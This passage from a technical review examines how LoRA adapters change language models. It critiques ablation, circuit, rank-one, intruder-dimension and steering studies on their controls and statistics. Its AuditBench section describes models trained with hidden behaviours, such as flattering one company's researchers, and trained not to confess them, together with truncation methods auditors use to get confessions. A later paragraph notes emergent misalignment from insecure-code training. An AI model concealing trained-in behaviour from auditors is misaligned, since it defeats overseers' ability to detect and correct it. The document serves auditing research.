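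However, Perlman and colleagues left the MLP updates on in every test. The base model has no MLP updates, so the gain of 0.4 includes whatever they contribute on their own, which could be a lot. When the researchers kept the attention update in just one layer, the improvement was nearly the same for every layer except 14 and 29, as one would expect if most of it came from the MLP updates. A run with only the MLP updates on would provide the missing baseline.

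The two tests agreed about the middle layers but not about the last ones. Many heads in layers 25–32 improved the results when theirs was the only attention update, yet omitting the updates of several heads in layers 19–32 from the full adapter slightly improved it. Perlman and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to redundancy, which can explain why omitting an update does no harm but not why it would help. The improvements may be too small to need an explanation, however.

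They also compared these effects with changes in where the heads attend. Groups of layers that mattered more had also learned to attend more to rare words, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in the keep test. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring groups share five of their six layers and so are bound to give similar values on both measures. With smaller groups, the correlation was about 0.8.

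### Freezing the directions an adapter writes to

The individual columns of B are arbitrary, but the set of directions they span is not, since replacing B with BM leaves it unchanged. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, make use of this. They rewrite the update as

BA = UCA, where C = UᵀB

The columns of U are perpendicular, have length one, and span the same directions as the columns of B. *Learned-Basis LoRA* starts with ordinary LoRA training, then freezes U and continues to train only C and A, so the adapter can no longer write in new directions. The conversion itself doesn't alter the model, and accuracy was the same before and after it in all 14 cases checked.

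The experiments used 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, mostly on mathematics questions. Accuracy depended on when U was frozen. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen reached 53.1 per cent when U was frozen after 300 of 400 training steps, but only 31.5 per cent when it was frozen after 100. In the second case, accuracy was 37.1 per cent when U was frozen, so the remaining 300 steps lowered it.

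The main experiment involves no further training. It takes an ordinary trained adapter and splits each B into the part inside the learned directions, UUᵀB, and the part outside them, B − UUᵀB. The model then runs with only one of the two parts. These are the accuracies on GSM8K:

| Model | Base model | Full adapter | Inside only | Outside only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.4% | 61.3% | 53.1% | 29.3% |
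| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.4% | 61.9% | 60.9% | 47.1% |

The part of the update inside the learned directions recovers 93 per cent of the adapter's gain in Llama but only 72 per cent in Qwen. In Qwen, this part makes up 95.9 per cent of the update's squared size, so the remaining 4.1 per cent seems to matter much more than its size suggests.

Sato and colleagues compare this with random directions. Keeping only the part of Qwen's adapter that lies in a random set of directions gives 31.3 per cent, no better than the base model, and they conclude that the useful signal lies in the learned directions. But a few random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions will contain almost none of any update, and these held 0.6 per cent of Qwen's. The control therefore mostly shows that an adapter stops working when 99.4 per cent of it is removed. A more demanding control would use other directions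 that hold about as much of the update as the learned ones.

A related experiment has the same weakness. It continued training Qwen from one partly trained checkpoint, inside either the learned directions or random ones. Qwen reached 57.0 per cent on GSM8K with the learned directions and 32.2 per cent with the random ones. The paper infers that the outcome of further training from the same state depends on which directions are available. But random directions cannot represent what the checkpoint had already learned, so that run more or less started again from the base model. On another mathematics test, its final accuracy was exactly the same as the base model's.

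The evidence that a few directions are enough is better. Sato and colleagues kept only the top two, four or eight learned directions in each matrix and continued training. For Qwen on GSM8K, accuracy was 55.5, 54.9 and 53.5 per cent respectively. The gap between the first and last figures is about five questions in a test of 256, which means little by itself. But in twelve runs across three tests and both models, keeping eight directions never scored higher than both keeping two and keeping four. Training continued after the cut, so the results show that two to four directions per matrix are enough to learn the task, but not that the original adapter relied on so few.

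They also ranked the directions from all matrices together. On GSM8K, the best 32 recovered 79 per cent of the full adapter's gain in Qwen and 75 per cent in Llama, while the best four recovered 41 and 22 per cent.

Removing single directions gave very uneven results. In Qwen, removing one direction at a query matrix in layer 30 lowered the GSM8K score by 14.3 points, about half of the adapter's gain. In Llama, removing the most important direction lowered the score by 0.8 points, or two questions, although it changed 16 or 17 answers on average. Most of these changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. An absolute score like that of Zuo and colleagues would have counted all of them.

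Sato and colleagues describe the important directions as "late", but their design largely guarantees this. Only what they call the last four target layers had adapters, so ablation could not have found an early direction. The strongest directions were in layers 28 and 30 of Qwen's 36 layers and layer 20 of Llama's 28. All the results come from two random seeds and at most 256 test questions. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that tests with rotated axes gave mixed results, so the individual directions may not be natural units even if the space they span is.

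### Keeping only the largest singular part

Singular value decomposition can also help audit models. AuditBench is a collection of 56 LoRA-tuned models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from a particular company. After learning its behaviour, each model was trained not to confess to it. The weight updates in these models tend to have a stable rank between 1 and 2, so a simple test is to keep only the largest component of each update matrix, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, in the hope that it carries the hidden behaviour and the discarded components carry the training against confessing.

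The truncated model then answers 15 prompts that invite it to confess, and another model reads the answers and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess is correct 85 to 98 per cent of the time when the behaviour came from documents describing it, and 18 to 38 per cent of the time when it came from example conversations. The latter rate is close to what auditors achieve without truncation.

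This does not establish that the two kinds of training occupy different singular components. Before the training against confession, the document-trained models admitted to their behaviour 59 per cent of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5 per cent. Truncation may just weaken the later training, which would help only if the model could describe its behaviour before that training. Scaling down the whole adapter without changing its directions would be a useful control. The method also depends on the hidden behaviour being simple. In a different model with 52 trained-in biases, truncation to rank one revealed none of them, and truncation to rank two or three revealed three.

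Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, found a similar divide when they tried to reconstruct written instructions from adapters. Writing models that used only the weights recovered at most 22.7 per cent of the key instructions, while retrieving the training document closest to the adapter recovered 26.9 per cent. They recovered 38.7 per cent by attaching the adapter to its base model and training a second small adapter to make the combined model write out the instructions. With the wrong adapter attached, this fell to 1.5 per cent, so the text did come from the adapter. But these adapters had stored their documents, and when an adapter had learned only from answers that followed the instructions, the trained writing models recovered 1 to 2 per cent.

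The largest part of an update can also be the wrong place to look, because adapters for different documents may share it. In Swadha and colleagues' measurements, the updates for different documents had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, and subtracting what they had in common left only 11.6 per cent of their squared size. A single network had generated all of these adapters, which may have made them unusually alike. When the researchers translated each update's output directions into words, the subtraction raised the share of the top 40 words that occurred in the right document from 40 to 73 per cent. An auditor with several adapters from the same source could subtract their common part before looking for the strongest directions.

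### Sparse autoencoders on what an adapter writes

Prasanth K also compared the features of the autoencoders trained on activation differences with those of the published autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B. The average cosine similarity between each new feature and the most similar of 16,384 published ones was 0.071. Prasanth K compared this with an expected value of zero for random directions and concluded that adapters write in directions largely unlike the base model's.

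However, zero is the expected similarity for a single random pair, and the best match among 16,384 should be higher. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.0167, and the largest of 16,384 such values is typically about four standard deviations above zero, or 0.067. The measured value is therefore almost exactly what chance would give. The comparison of whole subspaces has a similar problem, since the average angle between them was 74 degrees and two random subspaces of the same size would be about 77 degrees apart.

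This result could mean that the adapter's features are unrelated to the base model's, or that many of the new features stayed close to their random starting values. Comparing two autoencoders trained separately on the base model would help distinguish these explanations. The paper lists the lack of this comparison among its limitations.

A more serious limitation for attribution is that the tuned models gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts, so there was no change in behaviour to explain. Yet the activation differences were large, with an average length of over 320 in layer 38, which illustrates that the size of an internal change is a poor guide to its effect. Autoencoder features could still help describe an adapter, but only in a model that behaves differently from the base model, and with ablations to show which features are responsible.

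### Comparing circuits before and after training

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that reproduces the model's behaviour on some task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, compared circuits at successive checkpoints while fine-tuning Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer model, on arithmetic with LoRA. They chose tasks that the base model did badly. For example, it solved 18.3 per cent of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300, and ordinary LoRA raised this to between 72.6 and 80.5 per cent, depending on the rank.

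Each connection carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. To score it, they run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, such as the same sum with a different operation, and compute

score = |(a_corrupted − a_normal) · ḡ|

Here a is the activation that passes along the connection, and ḡ is the gradient of the loss, averaged over five points between the two activations. This approximates the effect of patching each connection without running the model separately for each one. The top 5 per cent of connections form the circuit.

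From one checkpoint to the next, the circuit's connections changed two to three times as much as its components, relative to the number of each. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components. They contrast this with earlier work, including the entity-tracking study, which they say showed that fine-tuning only adds some components to a circuit. However, their way of counting makes connections look more changeable than components. A component with 20 connections can lose 19 of them and still count as unchanged. A connection's score also changes when an earlier component sends different activations through it, so a connection can count as changed even if training altered neither of the components it joins by much.

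The circuits can also guide how an adapter's parameters are distributed across layers. *CircuitLoRA* finds the five layers whose connections changed most and retrains the model with rank 32 in those layers and rank 8 elsewhere. On the addition and subtraction task it reached 82.7 per cent, compared with 78.4 for rank-16 LoRA, which has more parameters, and 77.5 when the five layers were chosen at random. Each figure is the average of five runs. Because the method needs a circuit from an already tuned model, it is more useful for testing an attribution than for saving training.

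This is a flawed test because, in most tasks, the five selected layers also had a different learning rate from the others. The largest gain over rank-16 LoRA was in continuing number sequences, where accuracy rose from 83.4 to 92.2 per cent and the selected layers had twice the learning rate of the others. In multiplication and division, they had a lower learning rate than the others, and accuracy rose only from 95.5 to 96.0 per cent, though there was little room for improvement. The choice of layers may well have helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of the learning rate in these results.

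### Where the answers depend on the intervention

All of these studies find that some parts of an adapted model matter much more than others, but they disagree about where those parts are. The table also includes a result from *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals (2025)*, which zeroed the parts of a rank-one adapter and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed.

| Study | What it changes or compares | Layers with adapters | Where it finds the largest effects |
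|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Block outputs | All | Early layers |
| Perlman and colleagues | Attention updates | All | Layers 10–18 and 29 of 32 |
| *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* | Adapter parts | Early to late | Middle to late layers, especially MLP parts |
| Sato and colleagues | Output directions | Four later layers | Layers 28 and 30 of 36; layer 20 of 28 |
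| Wang and colleagues | Connection scores before and after training | All | Mostly middle layers |

The models and tasks also differ, so the interventions cannot explain all of the disagreement. But the interventions probably explain why only Zuo and colleagues found the early layers most important. Disabling an early block damages everything that later layers compute from it, including abilities unrelated to fine-tuning. Restoring an early layer's base weights removes only what training added there. Both studies that removed parts of an update from adapters spanning the model found larger effects in later layers.

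Comparisons within a single adapter are more informative, because only the intervention varies. Perlman and colleagues found that the middle layers of RankLLaMA mattered most whether they kept or omitted those layers' updates, so this result is fairly secure, at least while the MLP updates stay on. The last layers looked useful in one test but dispensable in the other. The omit test is the better guide for removing a behaviour, while the keep test is a better starting point for making an adapter smaller. In either case, computing the same score on the base model first is useful, since a component that scores just as high there may have little to do with the fine-tuning.

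## Rank-one adapters and how far they match full fine-tuning

Training an adapter at rank one leaves only one direction to read from and one to write to in each weight matrix. B becomes a single column b and A a single row a, and the adapted matrix computes

h = W₀x + s(a·x)b

where s is the constant scale. For each token, the adapter calculates one number, z = a·x, which measures how strongly the input points along a. It then adds that multiple of b to the output. Researchers can list the tokens on which z is largest, as they would for a neuron, and the factor ambiguity of higher ranks does not arise. Masiak and colleagues describe each part of their sparse adapter as a conditional steering vector, with a as the condition and b as the vector to add. Unlike theirs, an ordinary rank-one adapter keeps negative values of z, so it adds b on some tokens, subtracts it on others, and is almost never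 completely inactive.

### A rank-one adapter for reasoning

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai trained a rank-one adapter to make Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct reason at length before answering. They trained it on 1,000 reasoning traces and answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter covered four attention matrices and three MLP matrices in each of 64 layers, so it had 448 parts, 256 for attention and 192 for the MLPs. It had less than 0.03 per cent as many parameters as the model.

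They compared it with full fine-tuning on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond). They also switched off all the MLP parts or all the attention parts of the trained adapter:

| Test | Base model | Attention parts only | MLP parts only | Whole adapter | Full fine-tuning | Recovery by whole adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
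| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The recovery percentages are imprecise. AIME has only 30 problems, and the 73 per cent figure means the adapter added 8 correct answers where full fine-tuning added 11. Two more or fewer correct answers from the adapter would move the figure by 18 points. Over all three tests, the adapter added 64 correct answers and full fine-tuning added 75. A very small change to the model therefore produced most of the improvement, but the differences between the three recovery percentages may be due to chance.

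Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* helps explain when such small adapters are enough. Rank-one LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the model learns only from whether its answers are correct. One training run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt supplies at most one bit of information, the whole run supplies at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-one adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. Supervised training supplies far more information because the model learns from every token. In that setting, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first but fell behind once they ran out of capacity. Ward and colleagues used supervised training on a small dataset. They acknowledge that models trained on more data have probably learned things that theirs did not.

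### What the 448 numbers respond to

To find out what each part of the adapter responds to, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages on which its z was strongest and had a language model describe what they had in common. The same language model then judged whether one clear description covered all the passages. A single description fit for 22 per cent of the adapter's parts, about the same share as for a sample of the base model's MLP neurons. The adapter's parts responded more often than the neurons to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases used in reasoning. One part responded consistently to "Wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step.

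Matching MLP neurons in interpretability is a modest result, because those neurons are often hard to interpret. The passages that activate an adapter direction most strongly also show only a small part of what it does, because it adds something on nearly every token.

Ward and colleagues had more success with a sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 numbers together, so that one feature could describe a pattern across many layers. About 16 of its roughly 2,000 features were active on each token. The language model rated 62 per cent of the features as having a single clear meaning and another 22 per cent as broad but consistent. One was active on "Hmm" and similar signs of hesitation, another on "is" where it meant equality in a mathematical definition. Part of this improvement comes from the design, because a feature that is active on about one token in 125 is easier to describe than a direction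 that is always active. Ward and colleagues also suspect that automatic descriptions often miss a feature's true role.

Steering the model with the adapter's directions, to test whether they have a causal effect, gave inconclusive results. Noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal activation, and at that strength the model tended to backtrack, for example by writing "Wait". One possible reason is that the adapter works through many small contributions, so no single part does much at its normal strength. Another is that some descriptions are wrong about what a part is for. Steering at 50 times the normal strength cannot distinguish these explanations, because it produces activations far outside the range later layers usually receive. The descriptions are therefore evidence about when a part is active, but not about what it causes.

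### Why the shares do not add up

The ablations are better causal evidence. Ward and colleagues switched off one layer or one part at a time. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects on the output probabilities, and the MLP gate matrices had the largest average effect of any matrix type. But a change in the probabilities does not necessarily make the answers worse, so the benchmark scores in the table are more informative about reasoning.

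With only the adapter's attention parts on, the model solved 4 AIME problems, compared with 7 for the base model. A difference of three problems out of 30 could easily be chance, but an incomplete adapter can do worse than none because training adjusted the attention parts to work alongside the MLP parts. For example, the attention parts might encourage longer solutions while the MLP parts help the model check and finish them. With only the attention parts, the model might then start long solutions and fail to complete them, even though both groups are useful together.

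The scores therefore can't be read as shares of a total. On AIME, the whole adapter gains 8 problems. On their own, the MLP parts gain 4 and the attention parts lose 3, for a net gain of 1. Removing the MLP parts loses 11 problems and removing the attention parts loses 4, for a total of 15. On GPQA, the whole adapter gains 18 questions, while the separate gains add up to 8 and the losses from removal add up to 28. The numbers add up only on MATH500, where both methods give 33 problems for the MLP parts and 5 for the attention parts.

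Ward and colleagues conclude that the MLP parts produce most of the improvement. The Shapley values, which average the two ways of counting, support this for mathematics, where the MLP parts account for 7.5 of the 8 problems gained on AIME and 33 of the 38 gained on MATH500. On GPQA the split is nearly even, with the MLP parts accounting for 10 of the 18 questions gained and the attention parts for 8.

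Removing parts of an adapter after training them together is also different from training without them. Thinking Machines trained LoRA on only some of the matrices in two other models. Adapters on the MLP matrices alone did about as well as adapters on all matrices, while adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse, even with a similar number of parameters. In Ward and colleagues' adapter, removing the attention parts eliminated half of the AIME gain. If the results from the other models carry over, an MLP-only adapter trained from the start might have achieved almost the same gain as the full adapter. That would mean this adapter depends on its attention parts even though the model could learn to reason without them.

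### Training an edit to remove a capability

One can also use small adapters in reverse, by training them to remove a capability and then looking at where they changed the model. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, did this with rank-2 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix of Llama-3.2-1B. For a prompt with a correct answer y⁺ and a wrong answer y⁻, training reduces

log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)

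One penalty keeps the adapter's output small on general text, and two others keep its weights small and sparse. The stated aim is to make the correct and wrong answers equally likely, but the first term of the loss, as written, keeps falling if the wrong answer becomes more likely than the correct one. Only the penalties and the limited amount of training limit this, so the edit could teach the model to prefer wrong answers instead of removing its ability to tell them from correct ones.

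The edits lowered accuracy by 20 to 43 percentage points on five tasks, including translation and moral reasoning, but caused little damage elsewhere. Perplexity on general text was 11.1 before the edits and 11.1 or 11.2 after them. Average accuracy across 24 tasks was 50 per cent before and between 47 and 50 per cent after. Eight existing attribution methods did much worse. Causal tracing, for example, lowered accuracy by 38 points on the task of choosing the right name in a sentence, but raised perplexity to 104.

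This comparison is weak evidence about which method finds the right components, because Fu and colleagues tested the existing methods by adding noise to the ten highest-ranked components, while SCALPEL trained an edit to do targeted damage. A fairer test would train the same kind of edit in the components that each method selects, and in random ones.

Fu and colleagues also argue that capabilities occupy only a few directions, because higher-rank adapters removed them less effectively. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 points at ranks 1 and 2, 20 at rank 4 and 18 at rank 8. But a rank-8 adapter can represent every rank-2 edit, so its weaker result must come from training. One likely cause is LoRA's scaling factor α/r. If α stayed at its usual value of 16, this factor fell from 16 at rank 1 to 2 at rank 8. The test sets were also small, and a 20-point fall in translation accuracy amounts to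 between 4 and 8 questions.

To locate a capability, Fu and colleagues measure the size of the edit BA in each layer. The edits were largest in early to middle layers for basic language tasks, in middle to late layers for complex reasoning, and later still for creative tasks. These results may show where training could most easily disrupt a task without changing the model's output on general text. An edit can break a capability at any step the capability depends on, and the edit's size is an unreliable measure of its effect. Fu and colleagues also note that the directions they found are not necessarily unique or minimal. SCALPEL is therefore good evidence that a small edit can selectively impair a task, but weak evidence about where the model normally performs it.

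### Intruder dimensions

Similar benchmark scores do not mean that LoRA and full fine-tuning make the same change. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. They call a singular vector y of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it is unlike every singular vector xᵢ of the original:

maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε

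The threshold ε is often 0.5, and the search usually covers the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each matrix.

A small example needs at least five dimensions, because in n dimensions the largest cosine cannot be below 1/√n. Take a 9 × 9 matrix W₀ with 1.08, 1.06, 1.04 and so on down to 0.92 on the diagonal, and zeros elsewhere. Its singular vectors are the nine coordinate axes. Let v be the vector with 1/3 in every position, which has a cosine of 1/3 with each axis, and add the rank-one update θvvᵀ. The leading singular vector of the sum then depends on the strength θ:

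| Update strength θ | Largest singular value | Largest cosine with an original singular vector | Intruder at ε = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.09 | 0.88 | No |
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 0.48 | Yes |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.34 | Yes |

At first, the update only tilts an existing singular vector. As the update becomes stronger, the leading singular vector turns towards v. The new vector is still a combination of the original ones, which span the whole space, so an intruder does not necessarily represent a concept that the base model lacked.

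In Llama-2-7B models trained on mathematics or code, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders at LoRA ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning and, on mathematics, LoRA at rank 2,048 produced almost none among the ten leading vectors. The choice of α also affects whether intruders appear. In RoBERTa, a smaller model, fixing α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank produced intruders even at high ranks, with similar accuracy on the task.

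Models with more intruders tended to forget more, meaning that fine-tuning made them worse at predicting general text. The rank correlation between intruder count and forgetting was 0.97 in one set of RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and 0.59 in Llama-2-7B. Neither model showed a significant correlation between intruder count and test accuracy.

A higher learning rate could cause both intruders and forgetting, so Shuttleworth and colleagues intervened directly. They found the leading intruder in each matrix that had one and multiplied its singular value σ by λ:

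W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

The factor λ scales the intruder, from no change at λ = 1 to complete removal at λ = 0. In a rank-8 RoBERTa adapter trained to recognise duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 reduced forgetting by 33 per cent without affecting accuracy. In a rank-256 Llama adapter for mathematics, λ = 0.3 also reduced forgetting by 33 per cent, and accuracy fell by 0.1 per cent. As a control, scaling down neighbouring original singular vectors with similar singular values made forgetting worse.

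The intruders still contribute to the trained task, especially at low rank. In a rank-16 Llama adapter for mathematics, λ = 0.3 lowered accuracy by 15 per cent. In a rank-one RoBERTa adapter, λ = 0.7 lowered accuracy on one task by only 0.6 per cent, but λ = 0.1 lowered it by 18.7 per cent. Training seems to make these directions stronger than the task requires. The control does not show whether intruders are special, because the neighbouring vectors already helped the base model to predict text, so weakening them is likely to do damage. Scaling down the whole LoRA update would be a better comparison.

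The number of intruder dimensions in a layer can be misleading. *VeFA* (2025) reports that a layer with a moderate number of them can account for much of the update's size, and vice versa.

### The strength at which an intruder appears

Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that an intruder will appear when a random update is larger than the largest singular value of the original matrix. In the example above, this would require θ > 1.08, but an intruder is already present at θ = 0.2. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) derive a more accurate condition for each matrix.

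They start with a single-direction update θuvᵀ, where u and v have length one. A number λ above all the original singular values becomes a singular value of the sum when

(X(λ) − 1/θ)² = Φᵤ(λ)Φᵥ(λ)

Here Φᵤ and Φᵥ depend on how much u and v overlap with each original singular vector, and X depends on the products of these overlaps. Next they assume that u and v point in random directions. In a square matrix with n singular values σᵢ, each squared overlap is then about 1/n, and the positive and negative products in X cancel. The condition becomes

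1/θ = φ(λ), where φ(λ) = (1/n) Σ λ/(λ² − σᵢ²)

The function φ is infinite at the largest original singular value σ₁ and falls towards zero above it. A weak update satisfies the equation only just above σ₁, where the new singular vector is still mixed with the old ones. A stronger update satisfies it further away. The threshold is therefore θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀), where z₀ lies slightly above σ₁. If one multiplies a trained adapter by s, it should reach the threshold at

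s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

where γ = α/r and σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the adapter's product. The adapter as trained corresponds to s = 1, so an s* below 1 predicts that the matrix already has an intruder.

The formula has no fitted parameters, but the derivation does not determine exactly how far above σ₁ to place z₀. Moving z₀ from 0.01 per cent to 3 per cent above σ₁ typically changed θ̄ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in ordinary language models.

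In 9,840 scans of matrices from 18 adapters, 82 per cent of the theory's predictions were within a factor of two of the strength at which an intruder appeared. Assigning every matrix the median measured threshold of its adapter did about as well, at 83 per cent, although this requires scanning the adapter first. Shuttleworth and colleagues' simpler condition was right 71 per cent of the time but ranked the matrices slightly better. A variant of the theory that averages two choices of σ₁, one of which ignores isolated large singular values, was right 98 per cent of the time. Xie and Alanwar chose this average after seeing their own adapters, but it was also right 99.7 per cent of the time on six adapters from other developers, which is the strongest evidence for the theory.

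Real intruders generally appeared earlier than predicted, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Xie and Alanwar attribute most of this gap to the theory treating an adapter as a single direction that is random relative to the original matrix. Trained directions are not random in this sense, and an adapter has several, any of which may cross the threshold first.

The same account explains why full fine-tuning produces so few intruders. Its updates were spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the strongest direction typically reached 0.5 to 0.8 per cent of the threshold. LoRA has to put its whole update into at most r directions, so each direction is much more likely to cross the threshold.

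### Does crossing the threshold cause forgetting?

Xie and Alanwar tested the link between the threshold and forgetting by multiplying whole adapters by different strengths s. For a rank-256 Llama adapter with a median measured threshold of 1.74, perplexity on general text rose from 7.2 at s = 1 to 13.7 at s = 2 and 15,562 at s = 4. For a Qwen adapter with a median threshold of 3.80, perplexity at the same strengths was 6.7, 6.8 and 7.8. Across 16 adapters, the median threshold had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the strength at which perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value.

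Stronger updates are also larger, so another experiment kept the total size constant. The researchers strengthened the adapter either only in matrices predicted to be above their thresholds or only in those predicted to be below. In Mistral-7B, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. The paper describes this as a 240-fold difference, but perplexity grows exponentially with the prediction loss, and the loss itself rose about 3.6 times as much in the first case as in the second. In the Qwen and Llama models, perplexity rose only about 1.5 times as much in the first case. The location of an update therefore matters even when its size is fixed, but the very large difference appeared only in Mistral-7B.

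Location mattered less for reducing forgetting in practice. Limiting each matrix's α to keep its update below 70 per cent of the threshold reduced the rise in Mistral's perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 and improved its task performance. But reducing α uniformly by the same average amount worked about equally well. Training at half the learning rate reduced the rise to 1.12, with similar task performance. These controls suggest much of the benefit of weakening intruders comes from making the update smaller overall. The theory is still useful for estimating how large an update a model can tolerate.

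### What an explained adapter says about a fully tuned model

Ward and colleagues' adapter shows that a small set of changes is enough to produce most of the improvement in reasoning. Because the rest of the model stayed frozen, it also shows that the base model already had much of the machinery needed for better reasoning. It does not show that full fine-tuning uses the adapter's 448 directions, or that the adapter's features exist in a fully fine-tuned model.

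A rank-one update cannot spread over hundreds of directions, so its singular vectors have to look different from those of full fine-tuning. But different weight changes can have similar effects on the inputs a model receives, so intruders alone do not show that the two kinds of training produce different computations. Tests of behaviour are more informative. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model on insecure code. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes harmful on unrelated topics. A rank-32 LoRA variant caused emergent misalignment, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not.

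The models' internal changes also differed. The cosine between the overall change in activations and a direction associated with misalignment was +0.17 for rank-one LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. No LoRA rank produced a negative value. Earlier studies found that full fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment in other settings, so this is not a general difference between the methods. But here, an auditor who used a LoRA adapter to explain the fully fine-tuned model would have explained a behaviour that model did not have.

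*On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* suggests a more general reason for such differences. It reports that full fine-tuning tends to rely on simple features, while LoRA relies more on features that were already common in the original training data. If this holds for reasoning, the use of LoRA might partly explain why many adapter directions respond to familiar mathematical symbols and phrases.

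An explanation of a rank-one adapter is therefore a hypothesis that can be tested on the fully tuned model. Since a·x can be computed in any model with the same architecture, one could check whether it responds to the same tokens after full fine-tuning. One could also remove the component of the full update ΔW that reads from a and writes to b, which is (bᵀΔWa)baᵀ if a and b have length one. If removing all 448 such components left the reasoning scores unchanged, full fine-tuning would not depend on them. Transcoder adapters, discussed in a later section, more directly fit sparse modules to the difference between a base model and an existing reasoning model.

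## Training a single added vector in a frozen model

A rank-one adapter always writes in the same direction, but the amount varies from token to token. Fixing the amount as well leaves a single vector s, which the model adds to the residual stream h at a chosen layer:

h → h + s

Training updates only s, and the model's weights stay frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, s has 3,584 parameters, about one for every two million in the model. Researchers call s a steering vector. Many steering vectors are computed without training, by subtracting a model's activations on one set of prompts from its activations on another. A trained steering vector is learned by gradient descent on a task, as an adapter is.

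Steering acts on activations, but it is also a parameter update, because adding a vector s to the output Wx + b of a linear layer is the same as changing the bias from b to b + s (*Why Steering Works*, 2026). Where the vector is added can matter, however. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that bias training usually changes a block's output before the block adds it to the residual stream, while a steering vector is usually added to the stream afterwards.

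A rank-one adapter might add 5b on a token about money and nothing on a comma, but a steering vector adds s on both, so it cannot detect anything about the prompt. If steering changes the model's behaviour on some prompts but not others, the frozen components must be distinguishing between them. Training a vector therefore tests whether a behaviour needs any new ability to recognise inputs.

### Adapters that act like a fixed vector

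The first evidence that ordinary adapters can work this way came from out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts implied by its fine-tuning data to answer quite different questions. For example, a model trained on the distances from "City 12345" to known cities may later be able to identify City 12345 as Tokyo. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this task and two others in Google's Gemma 3 12B. In the second task, the model learns the outputs of an unnamed function and then has to describe it. In the third, the model learns to make risky or safe choices and is then asked which kind it prefers.

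They trained rank-64 adapters either on three MLP matrices in every layer or on the MLP output matrix of a single layer. For risky and safe choices, adapters in a single layer between about 20 and 30 did as well as adapters in all layers, and layer 22 gave the best result. For functions and cities, the all-layer adapters almost completely failed the out-of-context questions, while some single-layer adapters passed many of them. Single-layer adapters had high accuracy across the early and middle layers for the function 3x + 2, and some success in layers 14 to 16 for Tokyo.

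Wang and colleagues suggest that the single-layer adapters overfit less. An all-layer adapter could learn to calculate distances from City 12345 without changing the representations the model uses for other questions about a city. The comparison favours single layers because it uses the best of many single-layer runs but only one all-layer adapter. But luck is unlikely to explain the result for functions, which held across many neighbouring layers.

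The researchers recorded what each single-layer adapter added to the stream on 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity between any two of an adapter's additions nearly always had an absolute value close to 1, so an adapter that could use 64 directions was using essentially one.

This does not yet make the adapter a steering vector. If it adds 4b, 5b and 6b on three tokens, a constant 5b is a good substitute. If it adds 5b on one token and −5b on another, the absolute cosine is still 1, but the average is zero. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, give a more general account of when the substitution works. They scale an adapter by a strength t and approximate the activation h′ that it produces:

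h′(x, t) ≈ h(x) + t · ∂h′/∂t (x, 0)

Averaging the derivative over a set of inputs gives a steering vector that approximates the adapter. The error comes from the curvature that the straight-line approximation ignores and from the variation of the derivative between inputs. At the output of a single adapted matrix, the adapter adds exactly tBAx (leaving out the constant α/r), which is linear in t, so there is no curvature. The best constant vector is BA applied to the average input, and the error is the spread of BAx around that vector.

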